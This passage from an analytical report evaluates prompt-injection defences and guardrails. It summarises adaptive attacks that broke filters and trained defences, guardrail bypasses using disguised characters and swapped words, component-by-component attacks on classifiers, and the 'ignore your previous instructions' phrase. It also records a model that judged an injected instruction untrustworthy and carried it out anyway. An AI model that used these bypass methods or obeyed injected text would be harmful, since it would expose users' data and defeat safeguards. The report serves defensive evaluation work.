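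Some of the study's contributors had promoted or built the defences they helped to break. Sander Schulhoff, one of the main contributors, wrote Learn Prompting's page on the sandwich defence, and Chawin Sitawarin co-developed StruQ. The result for PromptGuard was to be expected, because Meta's model card had warned about such attacks.

### Why a strong attack may still not be adaptive

A few months earlier, Zhan, Fang and colleagues had broken eight defences in a similar way in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025). They attributed three of these partly to Learn Prompting: warning the model about injections, putting marks around external text, and repeating the user's request. They attacked agents built on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B, using 100 cases from the public test InjecAgent. Every adaptive attack succeeded in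 more than half of the cases. Without a defence, the original attacks had succeeded in 56% of cases on Vicuna and 9% on Llama.

Their experiments show how much more effective an attack can be when it is adapted to the particular defence. One of the eight defences rejects text that reads like gibberish, which GCG tends to produce. This filter caught 65% of ordinary GCG attacks, but only 1% of attacks when Zhan and colleagues switched to a related method that produces readable text. Another defence rewords incoming text to destroy carefully optimised strings. On Llama, ordinary GCG attacks succeeded against this defence in only 8% of cases, while attacks that allowed for the rewording succeeded in 54%. Testing either defence with GCG alone would have overestimated the protection, even though GCG is a powerful attack.

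Zhan and colleagues assumed white-box access to the model, the defence and the prompts, which a stranger writing to a commercial email assistant would not have. They also did not measure how the defences affect ordinary work. Their attacks controlled only the agent's first step, so they worked less often when the agent had to find private data and then send it out. On Llama, the attacks succeeded in 57% of these cases on average, compared with 87% of cases that required only one harmful action.

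### Commercial guardrails

Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested six guardrails in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*. One was Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, a closed commercial service. The other five were models that anyone can download, including the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the guardrail labelled the altered text as harmless.

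Twelve techniques disguised characters in the texts, for example by adding invisible ones or replacing letters with similar-looking symbols. These techniques did not use the guardrail's response, so they were a static test. Eight other methods were adaptive. They replaced or misspelled words step by step, using the guardrail's response to choose the next change. The table shows the share of 476 injections that each guardrail missed, averaged over the techniques. It leaves out the sixth guardrail, which detects only jailbreaks.

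| Guardrail | Unaltered text | Disguised characters | Changed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield | 41% | 72% | 63% |
| Meta Prompt Guard (first version) | 0.2% | 70% | 3% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 62% | 77% | 95% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 16% | 20% | 68% |
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 1% | 88% | 15% |

Azure Prompt Shield missed 41% of the unaltered injections, and disguising them raised that to 72%. Changing words in jailbreaks raised the share it missed only from 10% to 13%. Meta's Prompt Guard withstood the word changes very well but not the disguised characters, while the second Protect AI model showed the opposite pattern. A buyer who saw results for only one type of change could easily pick the wrong product.

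An open guardrail can also help an attacker defeat a closed one. When Hackett and colleagues used the second Protect AI model to decide which words in an injection to change, seven of the eight word-changing methods did better against Azure Prompt Shield. One method's success rate rose from 65% to 73%.

Altering a text to get it past a guardrail may stop it from working as an attack. In one published example, the alteration replaced the word that made a request for patient data suspicious, which also made the request vaguer. Hackett and colleagues checked for this problem but call for more rigorous measurements. The lead authors work at Mindgard, a security company with an interest in the subject. They began informing the guardrails' makers in February 2024, so the products may have changed considerably since the tests.

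### A smaller gap in 2026

In June 2026, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reported a less dramatic result for seven of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues had broken. For each defence, the researchers compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful of six adaptive attacks. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the adaptive attacks' average was 11.5 percentage points higher.

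These averages are not directly comparable, because the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive attacks on only 40, chosen because the undefended model was already vulnerable in them. With no defence, the highest success rate on Qwen3-4B also rose, from 46.2% to 57.5%. About half of the 20-point rise could therefore come from cases that were harder to defend and generally stronger attacks, rather than from any special weakness in the defences.

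Several defences also gave partial protection on this model. The best adaptive attack succeeded in 57.5% of cases against the undefended model, 30% against MELON, 27.5% against Prompt Sandwiching and 25% against MetaSecAlign. PromptGuard made no difference. The search attack had 200 attempts per case here, a quarter of what Nasr and colleagues allowed, which may explain part of the disagreement. The 25% figure represents ten successful attacks in 40 cases, so the true rate could be a good deal higher or lower.

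### Replications, repairs and defences that held

Other researchers have since attacked MetaSecAlign in different ways. *Claudini* (2026) used attack algorithms that AI agents had devised while working on unrelated models. *LocalAlign* (2026) tested the defence on unfamiliar kinds of documents, *SecOPD* (2026) trained an attacker against it, and *Heads of Security* (2026) repeated a test that MetaSecAlign's makers had used.

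| Source of the figure | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| MetaSecAlign's makers, on AgentDojo | Fixed | 2% |
| Nasr and colleagues, on AgentDojo | Search with up to 800 attempts | 96% |
| *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, on AgentDojo with Qwen3-4B | Best of six adaptive attacks | 25% |
| *Claudini* | Best older algorithm, after tuning | 82% |
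| *Claudini* | Best algorithms devised by AI | 100% |
| *LocalAlign*, on one unfamiliar data set | Simple attacks without optimisation | 45% |
| *SecOPD* | Fixed | 28.9% |
| *SecOPD* | Basic adaptive attack | 5.5% |
| *SecOPD* | Trained attacker | 94.0% |
| MetaSecAlign's makers, on InjecAgent | Fixed | 0.5% |
| *Heads of Security*, on InjecAgent | Fixed | 5% |

Together, these tests show that a strong attacker can break MetaSecAlign. The trained attacker in *SecOPD* succeeded 94.0% of the time against the defence, only slightly less than the 97.9% it achieved without it. The basic adaptive attack succeeded less often than the fixed attacks, so a defence can pass an adaptive test because the attack was weak.

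The 0.5% attack success rate on InjecAgent is partly due to the test's format. According to *Heads of Security*, 90–95% of MetaSecAlign's outputs in that format were invalid, and the scoring counted them as failed attacks. The defence still helped in a format that suited the model better, where attacks succeeded in 5% of cases, compared with 16% for the undefended model.

StruQ and MetaSecAlign's predecessor, SecAlign, also failed in two other studies, which *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* summarises. In one, an adaptive version of GCG succeeded almost every time against StruQ and up to 88% of the time against SecAlign. In the other, an attack tailored to the models' architecture succeeded up to 85–95% of the time against StruQ, SecAlign and a successor.

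Some proposed repairs apply the lesson from image classifiers and train the model on attacks that an automated attacker generates. RETA, the repair proposed in the June 2026 study, also rewards the model for checking whether each tool call follows from the user's request. On Qwen3-4B, none of the six adaptive attacks succeeded against RETA in more than 7.5% of cases, and the defended model completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as the undefended one (60.8%, compared with 61.9%). In an early experiment, training on generated attacks that relied mostly on two tricks made the model more vulnerable to an unfamiliar kind, which succeeded in 30.7% of cases instead of 25.7%. RETA therefore rewards its automated attacker for variety. Even so, the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that an instruction was untrustworthy and then carried it out.

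The repair in *SecOPD* reduced the trained attacker's success rate from 94.0% to 9.0%. *SecPO* (2026) also reports better resistance to adaptive attacks than MetaSecAlign, without a loss of usefulness. These are large improvements, but in each case the people who proposed the repair also ran the attacks. The history of image defences is a reason to wait for independent attacks before relying on these results.

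Defences outside the model have done better in the few adaptive tests so far. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* tested Progent, which uses rules in code to decide which tool calls an agent may make. Progent cut the average success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get past it reached only 2.6%. The researchers used one weak model and one handwritten attack template, and they say a stronger, optimised attack is still untested. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), only one of nine configurations withstood the attacks, and it used ordinary code to check the output. Nasr and colleagues left out systems such as CaMeL, which plan before reading untrusted text, because their attacks were bound to fail against these systems in most of the scenarios.

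### Newer models and stronger attackers

The latest models resist older attacks much better. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), all at Google DeepMind, report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that attacks from a large public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. They wanted to know whether this meant the problem was solved.

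The attacker consisted of 16 AI agents in eight teams. The agents shared notes and could see each other's best attempts, and together they had 320 attempts per scenario. In each of 100 scenarios, they tried to make the target model call a harmless tool unrelated to the user's request, such as one for recording a blood pressure reading. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 87% of scenarios when the attacker had 150 attempts and in 66% with all 320. The open models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash resisted in only 1%.

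Those results are for attacks by Gemini 4 Argon itself. When any of three weaker Gemini models attacked Argon, it resisted 150 attempts in every scenario. A test with last year's model as the attacker would have suggested that Argon was completely robust. Any such result may need revising when a better attacker becomes available.

Using harmless goals probably makes the models look more vulnerable than they would be to theft or fraud, because a model that follows harmless injected instructions may still refuse obviously harmful ones. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals deliberately, to measure a model's ability to ignore injected instructions separately from its ability to recognize danger. They also switched off Google's protections outside the model. In a smaller test with an older Gemini model and these protections on, a version of their attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios with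 25 attempts each, and a publicly available attack succeeded in 2.

Independent checks are difficult because most researchers do not release their attack programs, for fear of misuse. Some older methods have also become less useful. Kurakin and colleagues cite *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) as evidence that optimisation-based attacks, such as GCG, work less well on larger and newer models.

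### Can a broken defence still deserve a recommendation?

A successful adaptive attack refutes a guarantee that covers that attacker. Guidance can still recommend the defence if it leaves the developer better off, which depends on who will attack the application and how much the defence impairs ordinary use. Nasr and colleagues measured both this impairment and how much the defence delays an attacker. The figures below are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the last column leaves out scenarios in which the search never succeeded.

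| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of fixed attacks | Median attempts before the search succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 22 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 20 |
| Protect AI's detector | 39% | 15% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 46 |

Prompt Sandwiching barely reduces the number of tasks the agent completes in this test and stops some fixed attacks, so a developer could reasonably adopt it. PIGuard stops all of the fixed attacks, but the agent then completes only about half as many tasks as before. Few companies would accept that, and Nasr and colleagues doubt whether such filters would remain as robust if their owners adjusted them to block harmless text less often. Model Armor performed poorly on both measures, although customers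 can change its settings.

Nasr and colleagues argue that security tests should assume a capable attacker who knows the design. Makers of the broken defences could object that real attackers have less to work with. They may not see a filter's confidence score, which shows whether a revision has helped, and they can hardly send the same person 800 emails without attracting attention. But Nasr and colleagues point out that contestants succeeded even with limited feedback, and the search typically needed only a few dozen attempts. An attacker can also make these attempts without contacting the target, by downloading Prompt Guard 2 or paying for access to Model Armor.

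The objection is stronger for the assistant as a whole. An outside attacker does not see which tools the assistant calls, and an attack that works on a copy may fail on the original if the two use different models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* cites a large contest in which attacks often did not carry over between open models and the leading commercial ones. The high success rates therefore apply to an attacker who can practise on a close copy, and probably overstate the danger from one who cannot.

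The researchers mostly tested one defence at a time, while vendors recommend using several. Zhan and colleagues accept that a combination could be stronger. Nasr and colleagues paired each external defence with MetaSecAlign, and the search still succeeded in 64% of scenarios with PIGuard and in 82% or more with each of the others. These results show that attacks can still beat those pairs, but they don't cover combinations that include limits on what the agent can do.

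The 12 defences were not all tested in the same way, and Nasr and colleagues warn readers not to rank them by these results. The differences matter to a developer choosing between two filters, but they do little to support the claim that any of the 12 is secure, because one fair test in which attacks regularly succeed is enough to refute that claim.

Nasr and colleagues accept that filters stop some casual attackers. How many they stop depends on the attacks. In their test, PromptGuard reduced the success rate of the fixed attack only from 30% to 26%. But in the June 2026 study, on Qwen3-4B, PromptGuard completely stopped two of five fixed attacks, which had succeeded about a quarter of the time without a defence, and nearly stopped one more. One of the two it stopped completely uses the well-known trick of telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. PromptGuard reduced the success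 rate of another of the five, which names the tools it wants the agent to use, only from 41.9% to 31.2%.

This fits the narrow definition of an injection in Meta's model card. Blocking a document can also keep the agent from completing the user's task when the user needs the rest of the document. Under the attack that tells the model to ignore its instructions, agents with PromptGuard completed the user's task in 19.5% of cases, compared with 46.0% for agents without it.

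Guidance for the email assistant could fairly recommend Prompt Guard 2 for catching familiar attacks, if it also states that the filter may withhold mail the user needs and does not justify letting the assistant send messages without approval.

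## What an attack success rate shows

Researchers have measured attack success rates of 2%, 25% and 96% against MetaSecAlign on AgentDojo, the public test for agents. All three figures may be correct, because the researchers used different attacks, budgets and base models. The developer of the email assistant can therefore learn little from such a figure without knowing what the testers counted, how many attempts the attacker had, who the attacker was, which scenarios the test covered and who judged success.

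### What the testers counted

Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* shows how much a success rate depends on whether it counts prompts or attacks. The company, which makes software for testing AI applications, sent the model 4,229 prompts. It grouped them into attacks, each of which could take several prompts, and reported the share of attacks that succeeded. Plain harmful requests succeeded in 9 of 210 cases (4.3%), single-message jailbreaks in 122 of 200 (61.0%), and jailbreaks spread over a conversation in 161 of 205 (78.5%). Overall, 47% of the attacks succeeded. If each successful attack contained one successful prompt, 7% of the prompts succeeded.

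A rate per attempt helps to estimate how many hostile emails will get through in a day, while a rate per scenario is better for judging whether a persistent attacker will eventually succeed. Summaries can leave unclear which rate they report. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, sums up a test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on coding tasks as "0.41%" success for adaptive attacks, with "200 attempts/scenario". If 0.41% is the rate per scenario, an attacker who makes 200 attempts will almost always fail. If it is the rate per attempt, and the attempts are independent, the same attacker has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

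The result also depends on the attacker. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, ran a public contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into 13 models. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that at least one attempt succeeded against each model. OpenAI later used its own copy of the contest to test GPT-Red, a language model that it had trained to attack other models. Against GPT-5.1, human attackers had succeeded in 13% of the scenarios, and GPT-Red succeeded in 84%. By contrast, Nasr and colleagues had found that people beat their automated search, so testers cannot assume that either human or automated attackers are stronger.

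The success rate depends just as much on the test scenarios. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) ran three public tests of indirect injection on Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, with no defences added. Attacks succeeded in 1.0% of cases on the basic version of InjecAgent, 39.5% on AgentDojo and 53.4% on AgentDyn, whose longer tasks can include legitimate instructions from third parties. A vendor who tested only on the basic version of InjecAgent could have called the undefended model robust.

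Finally, a person or a model has to judge which attacks succeeded. Promptfoo mostly used a language model, with human review for the most serious categories. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand, in case some had exploited a weakness in the scoring. Such checks matter most when rates are low. An automatic judge that wrongly counts one harmless output in 200 as a success will produce a rate of 0.5% even if every attack failed.

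### From one attempt to many

Suppose that 1% of attempts succeed and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of the next. Each attempt fails with probability 0.99, so 100 attempts all fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

Real attempts are seldom independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. It overestimates the chance of success if scenarios differ greatly in difficulty. An average success rate of 1% could mean that an attack always works in one scenario out of 100 and never works in the other 99, however many times the attacker repeats it.

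Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 show this effect. According to the technology site VentureBeat, a single injection succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with safeguards off. If attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached 79% after eight attempts. The measured rate was 78.6% after 200, probably because some scenarios were easy to attack and nearly every attempt failed in others.

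The formula gives too low a figure if attackers learn from their failures. When Kurakin and colleagues used a team of AI agents to attack Gemini 4 Argon, the agents succeeded in 13% of scenarios with 150 attempts and in 34% with 320. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the 13% result would imply about 26% at 320 attempts. With only 100 scenarios, luck could account for part of the difference, but a higher rate is what one would expect from agents that share notes on what almost worked.

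Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) studied repetition on a much larger scale in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Their method makes random changes to a forbidden request, for example by shuffling letters or switching capitals, and submits one version after another until the model complies. With 10,000 versions per request, it succeeded for 89% of requests against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models are now old, but the way success grew with the number of attempts N is still instructive. It approximately followed a power law,

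−log(attack success rate) ≈ a × N^(−b),

where a and b are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each model. Every tenfold increase in N divides the left-hand side by the same number.

If b = 0.3 and the success rate is 50% after 100 attempts, for example, the law predicts 71% after 1,000 attempts and 84% after 10,000. If every request had the same independent chance of success on each attempt, the rate would reach 99.9% after 1,000. The slower growth is typical of a mixture of easy and hard requests, and it means the rate keeps rising long after a short test would have stopped. Hughes and colleagues could forecast the success rate after many attempts from the rates after fewer attempts, but readers can't do this if a tester reports the rate for only one number of attempts.

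In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Jain, Hartmann and Li had a language model attack other models in 21 scenarios. The attacker saw each reply and could change its approach, while the defending model started afresh every round. On the attacker's first turn, 0–1% of attacks succeeded. Over 15 rounds, the rate was 8.3% against Claude Opus 4.6, 11.1% against GPT-5.4 and 19.0% against a Gemini model.

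Some of the increase may come from repetition rather than adaptation. An attacker who learned nothing from the replies but made 15 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would succeed at least once 14% of the time. To separate the effects of repetition and adaptation, the researchers would have to compare their attacker with one that makes 15 attempts without seeing the replies. The developer of the email assistant can treat the combined effect as the relevant one, since a real attacker may both repeat and adapt.

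The choice of attacker mattered here too, as three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. The averages also hid large differences between scenarios. The published totals imply that each defending model faced 315 attacks, 15 in each scenario. In one scenario, nine of the 15 succeeded against Opus 4.6 and only one against each of the other two models. That scenario produced about a third of all successes against Opus, so its low average would be a poor reason to choose it for a similar application.

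### Prompt injection in model safety reports

Model makers report their own tests in system cards. The table below shows attack success rates for indirect injection. OpenAI's figures give the share of attacks that the model resisted, so the table converts them. Those for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the one for GPT-6 Sol comes from Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. The Claude figures come from Digital Applied and VentureBeat, which took them from Anthropic's system cards. For Google, the table uses the research paper by Kurakin and colleagues.

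| Model and date | Attacks | Attempts | Safeguards outside the model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's automated tests with GPT-Red | Average per query | Not stated | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same test | As above | Average per query | Not stated | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 | OpenAI's test of indirect injection | Not stated with the figure | Not stated with the figure | 2.87% |
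| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's contests | 15 per scenario | On | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same attacks | As above | 15 per scenario | Not stated | 27.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Adaptive, on coding tasks | 200 per scenario | Not stated with the figure | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Injections through a graphical interface | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
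| Claude Opus 4.6, same test | As above | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 2026 | Adaptive, by teams of AI agents | 320 per scenario | Off | 34% |

The companies used different attacks and tasks, so the table does not show that Claude Fable 5 is safer than GPT-6 Astra, or that Gemini 4 Argon is more dangerous than either. Kurakin and colleagues also gave their attackers harmless goals, which a model may be more willing to pursue than theft.

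Comparisons within a single test are more reliable. Anthropic's safeguards reduced the success rate against Opus 4.6 from 78.6% to 57.1%, a modest gain against an attacker with 200 attempts. On coding tasks, the rate fell from 2.09% with Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.41% with the Fable 5 generation. But Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts on an earlier coding test, according to VentureBeat. The later Opus 4.8 may have been more vulnerable, or Anthropic may have used harder tests by then. Readers can't treat the two results as a trend without knowing which explanation is correct.

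GPT-6 Astra was more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol in both of OpenAI's tests, but by different amounts. The attack success rate fell by a factor of about 18 in the company's internal test and about three in Gray Swan's. Gray Swan's rates cover 15 attempts, but this explains little of the difference. If the attempts were independent, converting those rates to single attempts would give a factor of about 3.5.

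A more likely reason is that OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red and then used GPT-Red's attacks for the internal test. The company's jailbreak tests included attackers that it had kept out of training, but it does not mention doing the same for injections. Gray Swan's result is therefore probably the better indicator of how Astra handles unfamiliar attacks. Even that comparison may slightly favor Astra, because OpenAI states that Astra had its safeguards enabled and does not say the same of GPT-5.6 Sol.

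Gray Swan's test also has limits. Its attacks come from contests held in the first months of 2026, so contestants did not write them against Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Gray Swan is an outside tester, but it has close ties to the industry. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the paper on its contest (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), as did staff of the British and American government institutes that test AI. Their involvement gives the contest technical credibility, but it was not an audit by people with no stake in the results.

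Anthropic also uses Gray Swan, and reported in June that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on one of the firm's injection benchmarks. Buyers could compare that result directly with Astra's 8.5% only if both models had faced the same selection of attacks, with the same number of attempts and comparable safeguards.

OpenAI's figures for different attacks are hard to compare, even within the same system card. The company averages injection results over queries, but for jailbreaks in conversation it counts the model as successful only if it resists every one of n attacks. The second method gives a much better idea of what a persistent attacker can achieve, and it produces a worse figure for the same model.

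An attack success rate also applies to only one model, even when another has a similar name. GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87% is nearly 14 times GPT-6 Astra's internal result, assuming that OpenAI used the same test. A developer who reads about "GPT-6" and then builds the email assistant on Sol gets much less protection than they would expect from the better-known figure. Newer versions are not always more robust. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the company saw jailbreak resistance get worse and adjusted how readily the models refuse high-risk requests. That finding does not concern injections, but it is a good reason to retest an application after changing the model.

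### When every attack fails

Attacks can have a success rate above zero even if none succeeds in a test. If the true rate is p, the probability that 300 independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. Zero successes in 300 trials therefore rule out rates above 1% with 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of trials approximates this upper limit. The result is 2.3% for the 129 browser scenarios in which The Decoder reported no successful attack on Claude Opus 5. The approximation is less accurate for very small tests, such as the 14 attempts behind OWASP's "Security score".

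The bound applies only to attacks drawn at random from the same source as those in the test. If all 300 were variations on "ignore your previous instructions", the test puts no bound on the success rate of friendly notes from a supposed colleague. An attacker who has seen the tested kind fail will try another, so a sample of past attacks does not represent future ones.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, discusses an agent that resembles the email assistant. It ran on Opus 4.6, and its instructions told it not to reveal credentials or run commands in response to anything in an email. All 6,000 attempts to attack it failed. By the same calculation, the success rate for attempts of that kind is probably below 0.05%. Willison agrees that training has made such attacks much harder, but he would still not deploy a system in which one injection could cause irreversible damage.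 He points out that 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail.

Automated attacks can fail for a reason unrelated to the defence. RAISED, the October 2026 paper by Dhouib and colleagues, proposes a method for training agents to resist injections. A frozen copy of the model first carries out tasks on clean tool results. A second copy is then trained on the same tasks, sometimes with injected instructions, to predict what the frozen copy would have written without them. On AgentDojo, this reduced the attack success rate against Gemma from 39.5% to 1.0%, while the share of ordinary tasks the model completed fell from 84.5% to 83.5%.

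These attacks were static. The researchers also tried PISmith, a program that repeatedly queries a model and optimises its injections against it. For most combinations of model and defence, PISmith found no attack that worked. Reporting a success rate of zero against an adaptive attacker would have made those defences look excellent.

Dhouib and colleagues declined to do so, because PISmith learns from the rewards it receives for successful attacks. If every attack in the first batches fails, all receive a reward of zero. The program then cannot tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt, and its later attacks are no better than its first. The researchers wrote that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness", limited their claim to static attacks, and described resistance to adaptive ones as an open question.

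Their caution is justified, because other teams found that both Gemini 4 Argon and MetaSecAlign looked more robust when the attacker was weak. A failed attack is more informative if the same attacker regularly succeeds against the undefended model, because the testers then know that the attacker can find attacks that work. Even then, it may not find the one that would defeat the defence.

A low attack success rate can also come from an agent that does very little. An agent that never calls a tool cannot send a confidential figure to a stranger or answer the user's mail, so Dhouib and colleagues also measured how many of the user's tasks each agent completed. On AgentDojo, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemma from 39.5% to 16.1%, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 64.0% to 42.9%. With RAISED, that share rose from 64.0% to 80.5%.

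Training can also reduce a model's performance outside the tested application. The researchers trained another model, Nemotron, with SecAlign++, the method behind MetaSecAlign. Doubling the length of training reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 4.0% to 0.7%, but the model's score on one test of short programming tasks fell from 64.6% to 13.4%. Its score on another such test stayed at about 86%. A buyer who looked only at the attack success rate would have picked the version trained for longer and missed the drop in programming performance.

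### How many alerts are real

Even an accurate filter can raise mostly false alarms, because most incoming documents are harmless. Suppose the email assistant's filter flags 99% of malicious documents and 1% of harmless ones, and that one document in 10,000 is malicious. In a million documents, the filter catches 99 of the 100 malicious ones, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 99 of its 10,098 alerts are correct, or about one in a hundred.

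The false positive rate affects this share much more than the detection rate does, because even perfect detection would add only one correct alert. The table keeps detection at 99% and also uses the two false positive rates that Lakera publishes for its guardrail.

| False positive rate | False alerts per million documents | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | About 1 in 100 |
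| 0.16% | About 1,600 | About 1 in 17 |
| 0.01% | About 100 | About 1 in 2 |

A person who reviews the first filter's alerts will soon learn to click "harmless" without reading them. If the application instead blocks flagged mail automatically, users lose about 10,000 legitimate messages for every 99 attacks stopped, which may be acceptable for newsletters but hardly for a law firm's correspondence.

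The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how much of the mail is malicious. During a phishing campaign in which one document in 100 is malicious, half of the first filter's alerts would be correct. A vendor therefore cannot say how trustworthy an alert will be without knowing how much malicious mail the customer receives. Customers can estimate an alert's trustworthiness themselves only if the vendor publishes both the detection rate and the false positive rate at the same setting.

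## Whether several imperfect defences add up to security

Because single filters and trained models fail so often, most guidance recommends using several defences together. Security engineers call this layered defence, or defence in depth. The argument for it goes roughly as follows:

1. Each layer stops some attacks.
2. Different layers fail on different attacks.
3. So few attacks get past all the layers.
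4. So the remaining risk is acceptable.

Tests confirm that most defences stop some attacks. But the argument for layering them depends on the layers failing on different attacks, and guidance rarely offers evidence that they do. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable also depends on how much harm one successful attack can do.

### Two filters that each miss 10%

Suppose the email assistant has two filters, each of which misses 10% of malicious emails, and withholds any email that either filter flags. If the misses are independent, both filters miss 10% × 10% = 1% of malicious emails. If both filters learned from the same examples, they might miss exactly the same emails, and then 10% would still get through. If they never miss the same email, none would. For miss rates a and b, the joint miss rate can lie anywhere in the range

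max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(a, b).

Even a moderate correlation of 0.5 between the two filters' misses means that 5.5% of malicious emails get past both, more than five times the figure for independent filters.

Adding filters does not help against attacks that all of them miss. Suppose that 5% of malicious emails are ordinary-sounding requests that no filter recognises, and that each filter independently misses 5% of the rest. One filter then misses about 10% of all malicious emails, two together miss 5.2% and three together miss 5.0%, and no number of additional filters can bring the rate below 5%.

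The result also depends on how the application combines the filters. If the assistant withholds only emails that both filters flag, an attacker has to fool just one, and two independent filters let 19% through. Developers may still choose this arrangement because it reduces false positives. If each filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails, independently of the other, the assistant withholds about 2% of harmless emails when one flag is enough and 0.01% when both filters must agree. A product description that mentions "two layers" could mean either arrangement.

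All these rates describe a fixed set of attacks. An adaptive attacker needs only one text that passes both filters and still works on the model, and a joint miss rate of 1% means that some texts do pass both.

Layers of defence can still make it harder to find a text that gets past all of them, but how much harder depends on whether the attacker can defeat them separately. A lock with three ten-digit dials has 1,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most 30 tries. *STACK* (2025) applies this idea to a model protected by classifiers. The strongest existing attack the researchers tried failed against one of their classifiers, so they developed an attack that breaks the system component by component, with one method for the model and another for the classifiers. In the black-box version, the attacker learns only whether a classifier accepted or rejected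 a text.

### Microsoft's case for different kinds of layers

*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (July 2025) gives a stronger argument than the one above. Microsoft uses carefully written system prompts and Spotlighting to keep injected instructions from influencing the model, and Prompt Shields to detect them. All three are probabilistic, and Microsoft expects some injections to get past them.

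Microsoft also limits the harm that a successful prompt injection can do. Administrators can restrict which files Copilot, the company's assistant for office software, may use. Microsoft also uses code to block some known ways of sending data out, such as an image whose web address contains the stolen text. In Outlook, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it.

Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where possible, because they offer "hard guarantees". It describes deterministic detection of injections as an open research problem, and uses probabilistic defences for detection to make attacks more difficult.

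This version of the argument does not require the filters to fail independently, because an email that fools all of them still cannot get data out if the rules in code cover every way of sending it. But Microsoft claims only that a deterministic defence can stop "a particular attack", so the protection depends on its engineers having thought of every route. After an outside researcher reported that images could leak data, Microsoft blocked that route and looked for variants, including certain links. It gives no attack success rate for the combined defences.

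### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's unusually detailed published tests of layered filters show how layers can fail together. The tests concern jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the rates do not apply to prompt injections sent by email.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced a system with one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples based on a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to allow. The input classifier can also catch attempts to get around the output classifier.

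VentureBeat reports that nearly 185 people spent roughly 3,000 hours attacking an early version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers for a $15,000 reward. To win, they needed a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that produced detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but that a bounty programme turned up one universal jailbreak.

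Later tests found a weakness in using two separate classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered a forbidden request through harmless material, or had the model answer in innocent-sounding code words. The input classifier checked only the question and the output classifier checked only the answer, and either text could look harmless on its own. Anthropic replaced the pair with a single "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the question.

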